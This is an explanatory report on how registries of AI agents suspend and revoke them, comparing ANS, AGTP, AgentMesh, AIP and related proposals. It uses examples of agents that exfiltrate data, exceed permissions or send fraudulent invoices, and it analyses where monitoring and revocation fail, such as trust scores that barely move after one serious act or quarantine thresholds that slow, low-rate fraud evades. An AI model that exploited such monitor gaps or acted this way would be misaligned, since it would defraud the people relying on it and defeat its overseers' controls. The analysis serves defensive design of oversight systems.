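# Suspending and Revoking AI Agents: Registry States and How Revocation Reaches Those Who Rely on Them

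## What an agent registry is and why a valid signature is not enough

An agent registry is a service that records the identities and current state of AI agents and lets others look them up. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software on behalf of a person or an organisation. Agents buy supplies, book travel and sign contracts, often without a human checking each step. A company can track its internal agents with its own login system. A registry becomes useful when an agent deals with strangers, who need to look up who is responsible for it and whether they may still trust it. Any service, organisation or agent that has to make that decision is a consumer (also called a "relying party" or "verifier" in technical documents) of the registry's information.

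*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for such a registry, opens with an example in which a company's purchasing agent is instructed to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. The invoicing agent presents a web address and a certificate, and the purchasing agent, the consumer in this case, must decide whether to pay.

### What a signature proves

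A credential is a signed statement about an agent that a consumer can check. The signer has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it publishes. To sign an invoice, software computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if any character does, and uses the private key to produce a signature over that hash. Anyone with the public key can test whether the signature matches both the key and the invoice, and the test fails if someone has changed the bank account number along the way.

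A public key is a long number, and you can't tell from the number who owns it. A certificate is a statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular name, signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that consumers have chosen to trust. In ANS the name combines an internet domain with a software version number, and the registry checks that the applicant controls the domain before it issues anything.

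The purchasing agent can verify mathematically that the authority issued this certificate for this name and that the holder of the matching private key signed this invoice. These checks give the same result before and after the authority revokes the certificate, because revocation does not change the invoicing agent's copy. The revocation appears in the registry or in a list that the authority publishes, so the purchasing agent has to check there as well.

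A certificate carries an expiry date that a consumer can read without contacting anyone, but that date is fixed before anything has gone wrong. The sample registration that Courtney and colleagues print runs from 5 March to 5 October 2026. If a thief copied that agent's private key in April, the expiry date would offer no protection until October.

*Agent Name Service (ANS)* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025), the paper from which the second version grew, puts the two checks in separate routines. The first takes the data, the signature and the public key, compares hashes, and returns true or false. The second checks whether the authority has revoked the certificate. If so, it returns false at once; otherwise it follows the chain of issuers upward until it reaches an authority that the consumer trusts. A developer who calls only the first routine can learn that the signature is valid,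 but not whether the certificate has been revoked or traces back to a trusted authority, which also matters for the payment.

Even when no key has been stolen, an agent can produce a valid signature after its sponsor's authority has changed, or on transaction details that differ from the ones a human approved, as Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provable Authority*. They are ChainIT executives describing their own company's payment system, so they have an interest in the problem being large. But the point follows from how signatures work, and they concede that the problem is older than AI, because a finance director can hold a delegation that the company has since amended.

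Even a valid certificate may prove less than it seems to. Courtney and colleagues give two cases. In the first, an attacker registers a look-alike domain, such as payments-supplier.example.com, and obtains a valid certificate for it, because the most common kind of web certificate shows only that someone controls the domain. In the second, a genuine supplier passes a security audit and then quietly updates its model. The certificate stays valid even though the code behind it is no longer the code the auditors examined.

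Their remedy for the second case requires a new version number and a new identity certificate for every change to an agent's software. The registry also enters each registration in a transparency log, a public record that can be added to but whose entries can't be removed unnoticed. The log establishes which version the operator declared and when, but not which version is running. The draft's monitoring service compares an agent's published records with the log, and Courtney and colleagues leave proof about the running code to future work.

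### Three questions about an agent

The purchasing agent needs to know who the invoicing agent is, what it may do, and whether it has behaved well. A good answer to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others. The invoicing agent might be who it claims to be, but the supplier might have authorised it to bill only up to $10,000. Or its authority might be in order, but it might have sent the same invoice to four other customers last week.

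Courtney and colleagues confine their registry to the first question. Evidence about how well an operator runs its agent, such as audit reports, comes from outside parties, perhaps once a year. Evidence about conduct, such as settlement rates and disputes, comes from scoring services that may update in seconds. An agent acting for a human proves its own identity with its certificate and carries the human's authorisation in a separate token. So "active" in an ANS registry means only that the registration is in force, not that the registry has vouched for the agent's conduct.

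Hood (2026), in *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification*, uses separate fields for an agent's identity and its conduct. The specification is part of the Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP), a proposed protocol for carrying agents' traffic. An agent's tier records how strongly its identity was verified at registration. Tier 1 agents have passed a cryptographic check, Tier 2 agents have only an organisation's unproven claim, and Tier 3 is for experiments. The trust score, from 0 to 1, summarises how the agent has behaved. In Hood's example, a Tier 1 agent with a score of 0.30 has a well-proven identity but a poor record, while a Tier 2 agent has a good score of 0.85 even though nobody has verified its identity. Hood leaves the consumer to decide how to weigh these combinations.

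Computer security researchers study the remaining question, what the agent may do, under the name authorisation. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, observes that knowing which software is making a request is of little help in deciding whether to allow it. A service can also establish that an agent has authority for an action without learning which person granted it. Flanagan adds that a piece of software is different from one running copy of it, and that an agent may create another agent to do part of a task. A registry that revokes "the agent" must therefore specify which of these it means.

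### Old answers and missing answers

Even if the purchasing agent checks the registry, the answer reflects only the moment of asking and can go out of date immediately. Consumers often reuse answers because asking again before every action takes time and fails whenever the registry is down. A freshness limit is the maximum age of status information that a consumer will accept. Hood recommends stricter limits for trust scores when the stakes are higher, from 24 hours for read-only queries to 30 seconds for financial transactions. Consumers may set looser limits but must document the limits they enforce. The same reasoning applies to an agent's state.

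The limit affects the exposure window, which is the time from the first sign that an agent is untrustworthy until the last consumer stops accepting it. Suppose the supplier's staff notice at 9:00 that their invoicing agent is sending out altered bank details, and the registry revokes the agent at 11:00. The purchasing agent last checked at 10:55, received the answer "active", and keeps answers for 24 hours, so it can go on paying until 10:55 the next morning. If no other consumer accepts the invoicing agent for longer, the exposure window is 25 hours and 55 minutes, of which only the first two hours came before the revocation. With a 30-second limit, the stored answer would have expired before the revocation, and the purchasing agent would have learned of the revocation at its first check after 11:00.

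A consumer sometimes gets no answer when it checks an agent's status. If it fails closed, it refuses to proceed; if it fails open, it proceeds anyway. A purchasing agent that fails closed leaves honest suppliers unpaid during a registry outage, while one that fails open lets a thief get the money by blocking the status check. Neither setting is right for every transaction, but the case for refusing is stronger for an irreversible $50,000 wire than for a price list request.

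In the ANS design, consumers verify agents themselves and need no relationship with the registry to do so. The registry therefore may not know who is relying on a given agent, which makes it hard to warn them all when something goes wrong. Revocation lists, live status checks and push notices are different ways to get that warning to them.

### The specifications and their standing

Most of the detailed rules for agent registries come from documents that nobody has adopted as standards. ANS and AGTP are Internet-Drafts, working documents posted at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone may submit a draft, and it expires within six months unless renewed. Each carries a standard notice that it should be cited only as work in progress.

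Scott Courtney of the domain registrar GoDaddy, Vineeth Sai Narajala and Idan Habler of the software security group OWASP, Ken Huang of DistributedApps.ai, and Akram Sheriff of Cisco Systems wrote the ANS draft. Their April 2026 version is labelled "Independent Submission" and has an expiry date of 15 October 2026. Chris Hood of the company Nomotic wrote AGTP alone. It began in March 2026 as *Agent Transfer Protocol (ATP)* and soon changed its abbreviation. *Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP)* (Hood, 2026) argues for a new protocol because agents' requests now use HTTP, the web's ordinary protocol, where nobody can tell them from human ones. The IETF lists the 30 October 2026 version of the AGTP trust document as an individual draft in no publication stream. No IETF working group had adopted that document or the April version of ANS. Other efforts in the same field include the Agent Identity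 Protocol (AIP), Microsoft's AgentMesh specifications and OpenAgenet.

In drafts of this kind, a capitalized MUST marks an absolute requirement, and SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason. These words bind only those who choose to conform, so a MUST is evidence of what an author wants but not that any registry or consumer does it. Hood reports that existing implementations have shipped parts of AGTP's trust rules, such as the order in which a server fills in a missing tier, but also describes the trust document as an early draft with several placeholder parts.

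IETF working groups are also discussing agents. Flanagan describes a joint session at the IETF's 127th meeting between the group responsible for OAuth, a widely used system for delegating access, and the group working on identity for software that runs across several systems. A separate exploratory session covered delegation and traceability for agents. Flanagan says much of the discussion concerned problems that the internet standards community has had for decades.

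### How NIST frames agent identity

In *Back to the Future*, a post of 27 August 2026 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo similarly argue that most weaknesses in current agent deployments are old failures of identity management. People hand their own passwords to agents. Developers give agents long-lived keys that work for whoever holds them, and leave those keys in configuration files and logs. Fisher and Galluzzo want agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the person or system that operates them.

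That recommendation matters for revocation, although the post is about identity in general. If the supplier's invoicing agent logs in with an employee's password, nobody can cut off the agent without locking out the employee, and the service receiving the login may be unable to tell the two apart. A long-lived key keeps working until somebody remembers to cancel it. Fisher and Galluzzo note that many agents are short-lived but their credentials are not, and they recommend using existing tools to issue short-lived, narrowly scoped credentials. NIST (2026) then published final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse on 15 September.

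Both steps belong to a larger project. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how identity standards should apply to agents in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They treated identification and authentication as separate topics and asked about key revocation. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme note for Galluzzo's November conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The August post announced a sequel on principles for durable design, and on 27 October NIST published Booth and colleagues' *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* as the second post in the series.

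NIST has so far aimed the project at agents that an organisation can bring under its own management. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes in a client summary of the February paper that the project does not cover access for external agents from untrusted sources, though later rounds may. An invoicing agent from a supplier the company has never dealt with is one such agent. For now, the detailed proposals for handling these agents are mostly the individual drafts.

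## The states that registries give an agent

When an agent is no longer trusted, the registry changes its lifecycle state, the status that consumers see when they look the agent up. In the simplest scheme, suspension bars an agent but allows it to be reinstated, while revocation permanently bars it under that identity. The published designs depart from this scheme. One proposal has no suspended state, another lets some revocations expire automatically, and one working service will not revoke an agent that its owner has already marked as outdated.

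### The models side by side

Courtney and colleagues give an ANS registration one of six states. GoDaddy already offers an ANS service to developers, and its *Revocation* documentation page explains which registrations a customer can revoke. Hood uses four states in the June 2026 version of the base AGTP draft.

Microsoft has two models of agent status for AgentMesh, its toolkit for identifying and governing agents. The draft specification *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026) gives each identity one of three statuses. The preview software library *agentmesh 3.3.0* moves an agent through eight states.

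*OpenAgenet* (Xu, 2026) describes an architecture for registering and finding agents and the tools they use. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a four-state model based on a literature review, without a software implementation.

| Model | Not yet in use | In use | Paused | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANS draft | PENDING, PENDING_DNS | ACTIVE, DEPRECATED | none | REVOKED, EXPIRED |
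| GoDaddy's ANS service | PENDING_VALIDATION, PENDING_CERTS, PENDING_DNS | ACTIVE, DEPRECATED | none | REVOKED, EXPIRED, FAILED |
| AGTP | none | Active, Deprecated | Suspended | Revoked, also called Retired |
| AgentMesh identity | none | active | suspended | revoked |
| AgentMesh library | Provisioning | Active, Rotating, Degraded | Suspended, Quarantined | Decommissioning, Decommissioned |
| OpenAgenet | draft, registered | published, indexed | suspended | revoked |
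| Surapani and colleagues | registered | active | suspended | retired |

An ANS registration is PENDING while the registry checks that the applicant controls the domain. It is then PENDING_DNS while the registry verifies the agent's records in the domain name system (DNS). The registry records the activation in its transparency log, so an operator who cancels before activation leaves no public record. GoDaddy uses the same request for cancelling and revoking. A customer who cancels after the domain check also loses any certificates already issued.

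### Suspension and the way back

In AGTP, a DEACTIVATE request suspends an agent and a REINSTATE request returns it to service under the same identifier. Hood's example reasons for suspension include a compliance hold and a fraud review. During the suspension, anyone who requests the agent's identity document gets status code 503, which on the web means a service is temporarily unavailable. The server signs a record of each change and adds it to the agent's history, so an investigator can later see when the agent was out of service. AGTP also has a SUSPEND request, but it only pauses one work session and does not change the agent's registry state.

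Hood defines two modes that determine who may send these requests. In "open" mode, any caller can change the state of any agent on the server. Hood forbids this mode in production but allows it as the default setting. In "genesis_issuer" mode, the caller must prove that it is the registrar that signed the agent's genesis document, the founding record from which the agent's identifier derives. A supplier that used an outside registrar for its invoicing agent must therefore ask that registrar to suspend the agent if it misbehaves. If the registrar has shut down or lost its key, nobody can change the agent's state in this mode.

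AgentMesh stores the reason for a suspension as free text, and if that text contains the word "security", reactivation fails unless the caller sets an override flag. This test is crude, because an agent suspended for "private key stolen" could be reactivated without the flag, while one suspended for "routine security review" would need it.

The AgentMesh library keeps a separate record and allows only these changes:

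| From | To |
|---|---|
| Provisioning | Active |
| Active | Suspended, Rotating, Degraded, Decommissioning |
| Suspended | Active, Decommissioning |
| Rotating (changing its credentials) | Active |
| Degraded | Active, Quarantined, Decommissioning |
| Quarantined | Active, Decommissioning |
| Decommissioning | Decommissioned |
| Decommissioned | none |

Quarantine is for policy violations and anomalies, but an active agent can't go straight into it. Monitoring software that catches a violation must mark the agent Degraded before quarantining it, or suspend it instead. An operator can't suspend an agent during a credential change. The library records who started each state change but doesn't check that they had permission, so developers have to add that check. They must also keep the two AgentMesh models consistent, because Microsoft's lifecycle code has no revoked state and doesn't update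 the identity status.

ANS has no comparable pause for an operator who only suspects a fault. The registry can temporarily hide an agent from search indexes, but the operator must either leave the version active or revoke it permanently. Permanent revocation is less severe in ANS than in AGTP, because the operator can register a new version on the same domain.

### The older certificate hold

X.509, the standard format for web certificates, has long had its own form of suspension. An authority can put a certificate on its revocation list with the reason "certificate hold", and later either take it off the list or make the revocation permanent. During the hold, a consumer that checks the list treats the certificate as revoked.

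A hold applies to one certificate, whereas suspension in AGTP applies to the agent. In ANS, each agent has two certificates. A public authority issues the server certificate, which secures the agent's web address, and a private authority issues the identity certificate, which names the software version. The industry rules for public web certificates forbid holds, so at most the identity certificate could be put on hold.

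A lifted hold is also hard to see afterwards. Once the authority takes the certificate off the list, the current list no longer shows the hold, so someone checking an old signature may not learn that the certificate was on hold on the day of signing. AGTP's signed history avoids this problem if the server keeps it.

GoDaddy accepts CERTIFICATE_HOLD as a reason for revoking an agent, but its documented statuses include no suspended state, and the request has no option for lifting the hold. A customer who picks this reason expecting a pause may end the registration permanently, since the ANS draft treats REVOKED as final.

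### What revocation ends and what it leaves

Hood gives the clearest rules for revocation. A REVOKE request must include a reason, such as a detected compromise, while a reason for suspension is only recommended. After revocation, the agent's identity document returns code 410, which means it is permanently gone. The registry archives the genesis document and never reassigns the identifier, so a new agent can't inherit the old one's history. The human-readable label becomes available again after 90 days. Servers must refuse to REINSTATE a revoked agent. Hood doesn't state the same rule for ACTIVATE, so implementers have to infer it from his statement that revocation is irreversible.

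In ANS, the operator usually starts a revocation, but in some cases the registry must do so itself. Suppose the supplier sells its domain and the buyer registers an agent there. When the registry detects that the domain already has an active registration under a different provider, it must revoke the earlier registration. Otherwise the old agent would keep credentials for a domain that its operator no longer controls.

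An ANS revocation invalidates certificates and adds an entry to the transparency log. The registry also sends the operator a list of DNS records to delete. The operator could leave these records in place, but one of them points to the log, and a consumer that follows it would find the status REVOKED.

Microsoft's specification contradicts itself about whether revocation is final. According to the section on identity status, software must never reactivate a revoked identity. But a later section describes a separate revocation list whose entries can have an end date, after which the software deletes them. The software must also have an "unrevoke" function for removing entries by hand. Microsoft doesn't explain how the list and the status relate. If an entry expires while the identity's status is still "revoked", a consumer that checks only the list would accept the agent, while one that checks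 the status would refuse it.

OpenAgenet is less strict by design. Xu defines recovery as a new governance or publication decision that permits an action again, and doesn't limit it to suspended agents. He also wants every change of state to be tied to a particular version, identifier, governance fact or publication record, so that nobody can revoke an agent just by editing website text.

Revoking an agent doesn't necessarily invalidate the tokens, or short-lived credentials, that it already holds. GDP Labs' product documentation, *Agent Lifecycle*, lists a revoked agent's existing tokens as valid until they expire, just like a suspended agent's, even though it calls revocation a "permanent kill switch". AgentMesh has a similar gap because its validity test checks only the credential's own status and expiry date. Credentials last 15 minutes by default, so one issued just before the agent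 is revoked could work for another 15 minutes unless the developer also revokes the credential or checks the agent's status.

### How much a revocation covers

"Revoke the agent" could mean ending one software version, the whole agent, one of its permissions or everything a particular person authorised. ANS revokes one version at a time, so an operator has to revoke every version to shut down the whole agent. Each version has its own registry record and identity certificate, but all versions at an address share a server certificate. The DNS record for that certificate stays until the operator has revoked the last active version, so a consumer that checks only the server certificate can't tell that a particular version has lost its registration.

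AGTP's REVOKE covers the whole agent, because it retires the identifier itself. Singla (2026), in *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)*, another Internet-Draft, offers four kinds of revocation:

- full_revoke permanently ends the agent's identifier.
- scope_revoke withdraws particular permissions, which AIP calls scopes.
- delegation_revoke cuts off agents that received their authority through this one, which can itself go on working directly for its principal.
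- principal_revoke withdraws the authority that a principal, meaning the person or organisation an agent acts for, has given.

If an assistant that may read and send email starts sending spam, its owner can revoke its permission to send without revoking its permission to read. Services must then reject any token that contains the revoked permission, so a token that covers both reading and sending no longer works even for reading. The assistant needs a new token that covers only reading.

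Someone who leaves a company could use principal_revoke to withdraw everything they authorised without listing each agent. Under AIP's rules, tokens that depend on their authority become invalid immediately, although a service still has to find out about the revocation. Singla's description also allows a principal to withdraw authority from a single agent, but the field definitions accept only the principal's own identifier as the target, so an implementer would have to guess how to write that request.

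Whoever submits a revocation must sign it with a key belonging to an identity authorised for the target. They also choose a reason from a fixed list, which includes a stolen key, a policy violation and a finished task. Only the registry may use certain reasons, such as the one for an agent that has stopped sending its regular signal.

None of the four types is temporary, but AIP also has capability overlays, which can restrict an agent for a limited time. An overlay is a signed restriction with an expiry date, and it applies to one joint project or to dealings with one issuer. It can only tighten an agent's permissions. For example, a customer could lower an agent's spending limit from $5,000 to $100 until Friday, and the original limit would return when the overlay expired.

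### Rolling back a faulty version

Because ANS revokes each version separately, an operator can withdraw a bad update without giving up the agent's address. Suppose the supplier's invoicing agent works well at version 1.0.0, and the supplier registers version 1.0.1, which adds tax twice. Both versions are active, because the registry sets no deadline for retiring the old one.

Courtney and colleagues have the supplier deploy the code from 1.0.0, register it as 1.0.2 with a new identity certificate, and then revoke the faulty version, 1.0.1. Version 1.0.0 is still active, but software that looks up an ANS agent in DNS picks the highest version number it finds. Without 1.0.2, it would keep choosing 1.0.1 until the supplier removed that version's record. Version 1.0.2 outranks 1.0.1 as soon as its own record appears.

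After the rollback, versions 1.0.0 and 1.0.2 are active and 1.0.1 is permanently revoked. The log still lists all three. For a scoring service that tracks the domain, the history is continuous, so the tax errors can still count against the supplier.

A customer that approved only version 1.0.0 after an audit now has to trust that 1.0.2 runs the code the auditors saw, because the log can't prove it. The supplier also has to either leave the faulty version active for a short period or revoke it first and risk an interruption. Leaving it active may be tolerable if the fault double-charges tax, but it probably isn't if the fault leaks customers' bank details.

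### Deprecated, expired and deleted agents

A deprecated agent still works, but its operator is telling consumers to move elsewhere, perhaps because a better version exists. Deprecation does not imply that anyone did anything wrong. In AGTP, the notice may name a successor and a deadline, after which the registrar may retire the agent without further warning. Until then, the agent must keep serving requests with the same permissions, and the registrar can cancel the deprecation.

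Under AGTP, a registrar can't suspend a deprecated agent directly, because a DEACTIVATE request has no effect unless the agent is Active. If the registrar sends one, the server returns the success code 200 with a small marker showing that it did nothing. Software that reads only the code would report a suspension that never happened. To suspend the agent, the registrar has to return it to Active first.

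Hood also requires infrastructure to reject requests from any agent whose state is not Active. Read literally, this rule would let a deprecated agent answer requests but not send them, which is hard to reconcile with an orderly retirement.

An agent's registration expires on a date fixed in advance, so expiry is not a sign of misconduct. ANS describes the EXPIRED state both as needing renewal and as terminal. The renewal procedure covers agents that are still active, so an operator who misses the date would probably have to register the agent again.

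Deletion removes the agent's record. A consumer that looks up a deleted agent may get the same answer as for one that never existed, and can't learn that the deleted agent was dangerous. Surapani and colleagues recommend a retired state partly for this reason, since it keeps the records needed to show later who did what.

AgentMesh has separate functions for revoking an identity and for unregistering it, and an attacker might be able to exploit the difference. The registry must reject duplicate identifiers, but once someone unregisters a revoked agent, a new registration under the same identifier is no longer a duplicate. The registration rules then don't prevent it, unless the separate revocation list still has an entry for that identifier.

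### A deprecated agent whose key is stolen

According to GoDaddy's documentation, customers can revoke only active agents and certain pending registrations. A request to revoke a deprecated, expired or already revoked agent returns error 422. The error does little harm if the agent is already revoked, although under the ANS draft a repeated request would succeed without further effect. It is a problem for a deprecated agent, because the customer cannot revoke the agent even though its certificates can still be valid.

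Suppose the supplier deprecates an old version in June, and a thief copies its private key on 1 July. The version's identity certificate runs until 5 October. The supplier sends a revocation request with the reason KEY_COMPROMISE, but GoDaddy's service rejects it. The thief can go on signing as the old version for three months, and even a customer that checks the revocation list would find nothing wrong.

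The supplier could delete the old version's DNS records, but this protects only customers who look them up. It could ask the public authority to revoke the server certificate, but that would disrupt every version at the address and would not affect the stolen identity key. It could also ask GoDaddy's staff to intervene, though the revocation page describes no such procedure. AGTP explicitly allows the registrar to revoke a deprecated agent, so deprecation need not create this gap.

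The restriction might also interfere with a rollback. GoDaddy reserves the reason SUPERSEDED for an internal process that deprecates agents. If that process deprecates version 1.0.1 as soon as 1.0.2 is registered, the supplier will be too late to revoke the faulty version. A complete shutdown could have the same problem, because deprecated versions could still hold valid certificates after the supplier revokes the current one.

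GoDaddy's page mentions deprecated agents in the error description but leaves DEPRECATED out of its list of possible statuses. The live service may therefore behave differently, and a customer would do well to test it before an emergency. Until then, it is safer to leave an old version active while customers move away, and then revoke it without deprecating it first.

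## How evidence of bad behaviour leads to suspension or revocation

Suppose the supplier's invoicing agent starts sending invoices with altered bank details, and a customer notices when a payment goes missing. Before a registry can bar the agent, the customer's evidence has to reach someone who will judge it and has the authority to change the agent's state.

The published designs differ in how evidence of bad behaviour leads to suspension or revocation. AGTP summarizes the evidence in a score but doesn't specify the formula. ANS accepts reports from monitoring services, but only about altered records. AgentMesh software can revoke an agent automatically when its score falls too low. AIP leaves revocation mostly to the people and agents that gave the agent its authority. Most of these designs don't define how a defrauded customer can start the process.

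### AGTP's trust score

An issuer is the authority that computes and signs an agent's trust score, which ranges from 0.00 to 1.00. Hood defines three points on this scale. A score of 0.00 means that someone has attested that the agent is untrustworthy, or that its record is bad enough to warrant suspension or revocation. A score of 0.50 is neutral, and new agents should start between 0.40 and 0.60. A score of 1.00 means complete positive evidence of every kind, and issuers should rarely give it.

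Hood lists five dimensions that can feed into the score:

- **Provenance** is the strength of the proof of the agent's identity, including the reputation of the platform that registered it.
- **Attestation** is the strength of the signed evidence about the software the agent is running.
- **Behavioural history** covers how often the agent has exceeded its permissions or budget, whether it escalates decisions when it should, and how long it has been in service.
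- **Peer reputation** covers reports from other agents and from authorities other than the issuer.
- **Compliance** covers how well the agent has recently followed policy, including how it cooperates with audits.

The altered invoices don't fit well into this list. An agent that is allowed to send invoices doesn't exceed its permissions or its budget by changing the account number on them. The customer's complaint belongs under peer reputation, but Hood only reserves a place for that dimension in the draft and doesn't define how to collect such reports. An issuer may add its own dimensions, so it could count complaints, but it doesn't have to.

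The issuer also decides how to turn the evidence into a score. In Hood's sample record, an agent has 0.95 for provenance, 0.80 for attestation, 0.70 for behavioural history and 0.85 for compliance, with no value for peer reputation. These values average 0.825, but the overall score is 0.78, so the issuer must be using a rule other than a simple average. Two issuers can legitimately give the same agent different scores. Hood compares issuers to credit bureaus and calls the formula their intellectual property, but he recommends that they publish a description of it, including the weights.

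Hood warns against simple averages, and the sample record shows why. If the agent's behavioural history fell to 0.00 and nothing else changed, its average would still be 0.65, better than a new agent's. He proposes letting a low value on certain dimensions dominate the total. However, his examples of such dimensions are provenance and attestation, which would not help against an agent with a well-proven identity and a terrible behavioural history.

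Even a score of 0.00 does not suspend or revoke an agent. Someone with authority over the agent's state must still send the request, and Hood sets no score or deadline at which they have to. He advises consumers to treat a score of 0.00 as they would a revoked status. An issuer can therefore stop consumers who follow this advice from dealing with an agent, even if the registry still lists it as active.

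### ANS monitors and suppression

The monitoring services in ANS check that an agent's DNS records exist and are authentic, and that the files describing the agent still match the transparency log. In a sample report by Courtney and colleagues, a DNS record for support.example.com now points to a file named evil-card.json on another site. The report gives both the expected and actual values. If a monitor can't reach a record, it must treat this as a temporary network failure and try again later, so that an ordinary outage isn't mistaken for tampering.

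Monitors publish signed reports but can't change an agent's state. The registry must not act on one monitor's report alone. Each finding must include cryptographic proof, which the registry rechecks. If the registry confirms the finding, it publishes a suppression event, and search services that follow its feed remove the agent from their indexes. The registry can reverse a suppression. Courtney and colleagues don't say how long a suppression may last or what further evidence would justify revocation.

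Suppression makes an agent harder to find, but its certificates remain valid, so a customer that already has the address can keep paying it. The process may also start late. The draft's target for detecting a DNS change is under 24 hours, so a thief could redirect customers for most of a day before the first monitor detects the change. The registry then needs a second report before it can act.

None of this would detect the altered invoices, because the supplier's DNS records and description files still match what the registry logged. The outside services that score conduct can warn customers, but under the draft their scores don't affect the registration.

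The registry revokes an agent without suppressing it first when the agent's domain changes hands, or when its operator persistently fails to prove control of the domain. Monitors help detect sales by watching the owner's name in the domain registrar's records. A company that moves a domain to a subsidiary might look as if it had sold it, and if the registry mistook the transfer for a sale, it would permanently revoke the agent. The agent would then be out of service until the company registered a new version.

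### AgentMesh's threshold of 300

AgentMesh scores run from 0 to 1,000, and a new agent starts at 500. Policy compliance and security each count for 25% of the score, output quality for 20%, and efficient use of resources and cooperation with other agents for 15% each. According to Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), a draft specification, trust "MAY be revoked" at a score of 300 or below.

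Microsoft's *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring*, a tutorial for the accompanying software, describes a stricter rule. When an agent's score drops below 300, the software automatically marks it as revoked and notifies subscribed programs. The specification allows a person to review the evidence before deciding, but under the automatic rule that review can happen only after the agent has been revoked.

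The two documents also divide the scale differently:

| Score | Specification | Tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| 900–1,000 | verified partner | verified partner |
| 700–899 | trusted | trusted |
| 500–699 | standard | standard |
| 400–499 | probationary | standard |
| 300–399 | probationary | probationary |
| 200–299 | untrusted | probationary |
| 0–199 | untrusted | untrusted |

In the tutorial, an agent with a score of 250 is on probation, which is supposed to mean "under observation", but the software has already revoked it.

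The score also reacts slowly to a single serious act. Each new event moves the relevant dimension one tenth of the way towards its new value. The following figures assume that every dimension starts at its midpoint and that the total is their weighted sum. If a new agent tries once to send data outside its permitted boundary, its score falls from 500 to 487.5. If it keeps trying until its security rating is almost zero, and nothing else changes, its total approaches 375, still above the threshold of 300. An agent that broke both security and policy rules would need 16 violations of each kind to fall below the threshold. This might be a reasonable way to catch a careless agent, but the score would barely change after a single theft of a customer database.

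A separate monitor reacts faster. By default, it quarantines an agent for 15 minutes if the agent makes more than 100 tool calls in a minute, fails 20 calls in a row, or tries 10 times to use a permission it lacks. The quarantine ends automatically, whether or not anyone has investigated. The monitor would miss an agent that sends a few fraudulent invoices an hour, and it would quarantine an honest agent that keeps calling a broken service.

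The tutorial's sample code could make that second mistake much worse. It connects the monitor to the scoring software by recording a policy violation whenever a quarantined agent makes a call. On the same assumptions as before, about 40 failed calls in a row would push a new agent's score below 300, and the software would revoke the agent even though somebody else's outage caused the failures. An application could avoid this by blocking a quarantined agent's calls without recording them as violations.

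An operator can also suspend an agent by hand. In Microsoft's example, the reason given is "Under investigation for data exfiltration". Data exfiltration is the kind of single serious act that the score handles poorly, but manual suspension requires a person to notice the evidence and decide to act on it.

### Who may revoke an agent in AIP

Singla starts with who has the authority to revoke an agent, rather than with evidence of bad behaviour. The principal an agent acts for can revoke it, and so can an ancestor agent, meaning one further up the chain of grants that gave the agent its authority. If the supplier authorises an office agent, which then creates the invoicing agent, either the supplier or the office agent can revoke the invoicing agent. The registry must reject a revocation from anyone else.

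The registry can itself revoke an agent for only three reasons: the agent's parent has been revoked, the agent has stopped sending its regular signal, or its planned lifetime has run out. A principal or an ancestor can revoke an agent for violating policy, but the registry has no defined way to do so, even if it holds conclusive proof of fraud.

There is a good case for this rule. A principal doesn't have to prove misbehaviour to withdraw authority it granted, so the registry can act as soon as it has checked the form of the request, the sender's right to make it and the signature. A competitor can't get the agent revoked by making accusations. The rule works well when a thief has stolen the agent's key, because the supplier then wants the agent stopped as much as its customers do.

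Revocation fails when the supplier is the fraudster, because only the supplier and software under its control are entitled to revoke the invoicing agent. An injured customer can refuse to deal with the agent but can't revoke it for everyone else.

The registry may let the customer file what Singla calls an endorsement, with the outcome marked as a failure, but it doesn't have to. Such an endorsement raises the agent's public incident count but doesn't affect its state, and the registry must ignore the written notes when it computes a reputation score. Singla says that any service or agent may file an endorsement, but the acceptance rules require the sender to be a registered agent, so a customer whose staff pay invoices by hand would have to register an agent to complain.

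AIP can also revoke honest agents. It has no suspended state, so an agent that stops sending its regular signal for too long because of a network fault permanently loses its identity. An attacker who stole the supplier's key could revoke all of the supplier's agents, because the request would be correctly signed with an authorised party's key.

One version of a proposed agent registry for the Ethereum blockchain lets clients score agents from 0 to 100. The agent's owner or operator must first sign an authorisation for each client, so a dishonest one could avoid a bad review by refusing to sign. According to the proposal, people can also create fake clients to inflate an agent's reputation. The registry has no revoked state, so an agent stays registered even if all its reviews are terrible.

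### Why most flagged agents could be honest

If bad agents are rare enough, most of the agents that even a very accurate detector flags will be honest. A flag alone may therefore not be enough reason for a registry to suspend or revoke an agent.

Suppose a registry has 1,000,000 agents and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, are bad. A detector catches 99% of the bad agents and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 990 bad agents and 9,990 honest ones, so a registry that revoked every flagged agent would revoke about ten honest agents for every bad one.

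Now suppose the registry acts only when two such detectors agree. If their errors are independent, both flag about 980 of the bad agents (99% of 99%) but only about 100 of the honest ones (1% of 1%), so about 91% of the agents that both flag are bad. However, the registry misses about 20 bad agents instead of 10.

| Rule for acting | Bad agents flagged | Honest agents flagged | Share of flagged agents that are bad |
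|---|---|---|---|
| One detector flags the agent | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Two independent detectors agree | 980 | 100 | 91% |
| Two detectors agree, but the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 980 | 4,995 | 16% |

The last row shows how much the result depends on the detectors being independent. Two detectors might use the same underlying AI model or read the same logs, or one might copy the other's reports. Both might also wrongly flag the same unusual but honest behaviour, such as a supplier sending a year's worth of corrected invoices in one afternoon. An attacker who can forge the logs can fool every detector that relies on them.

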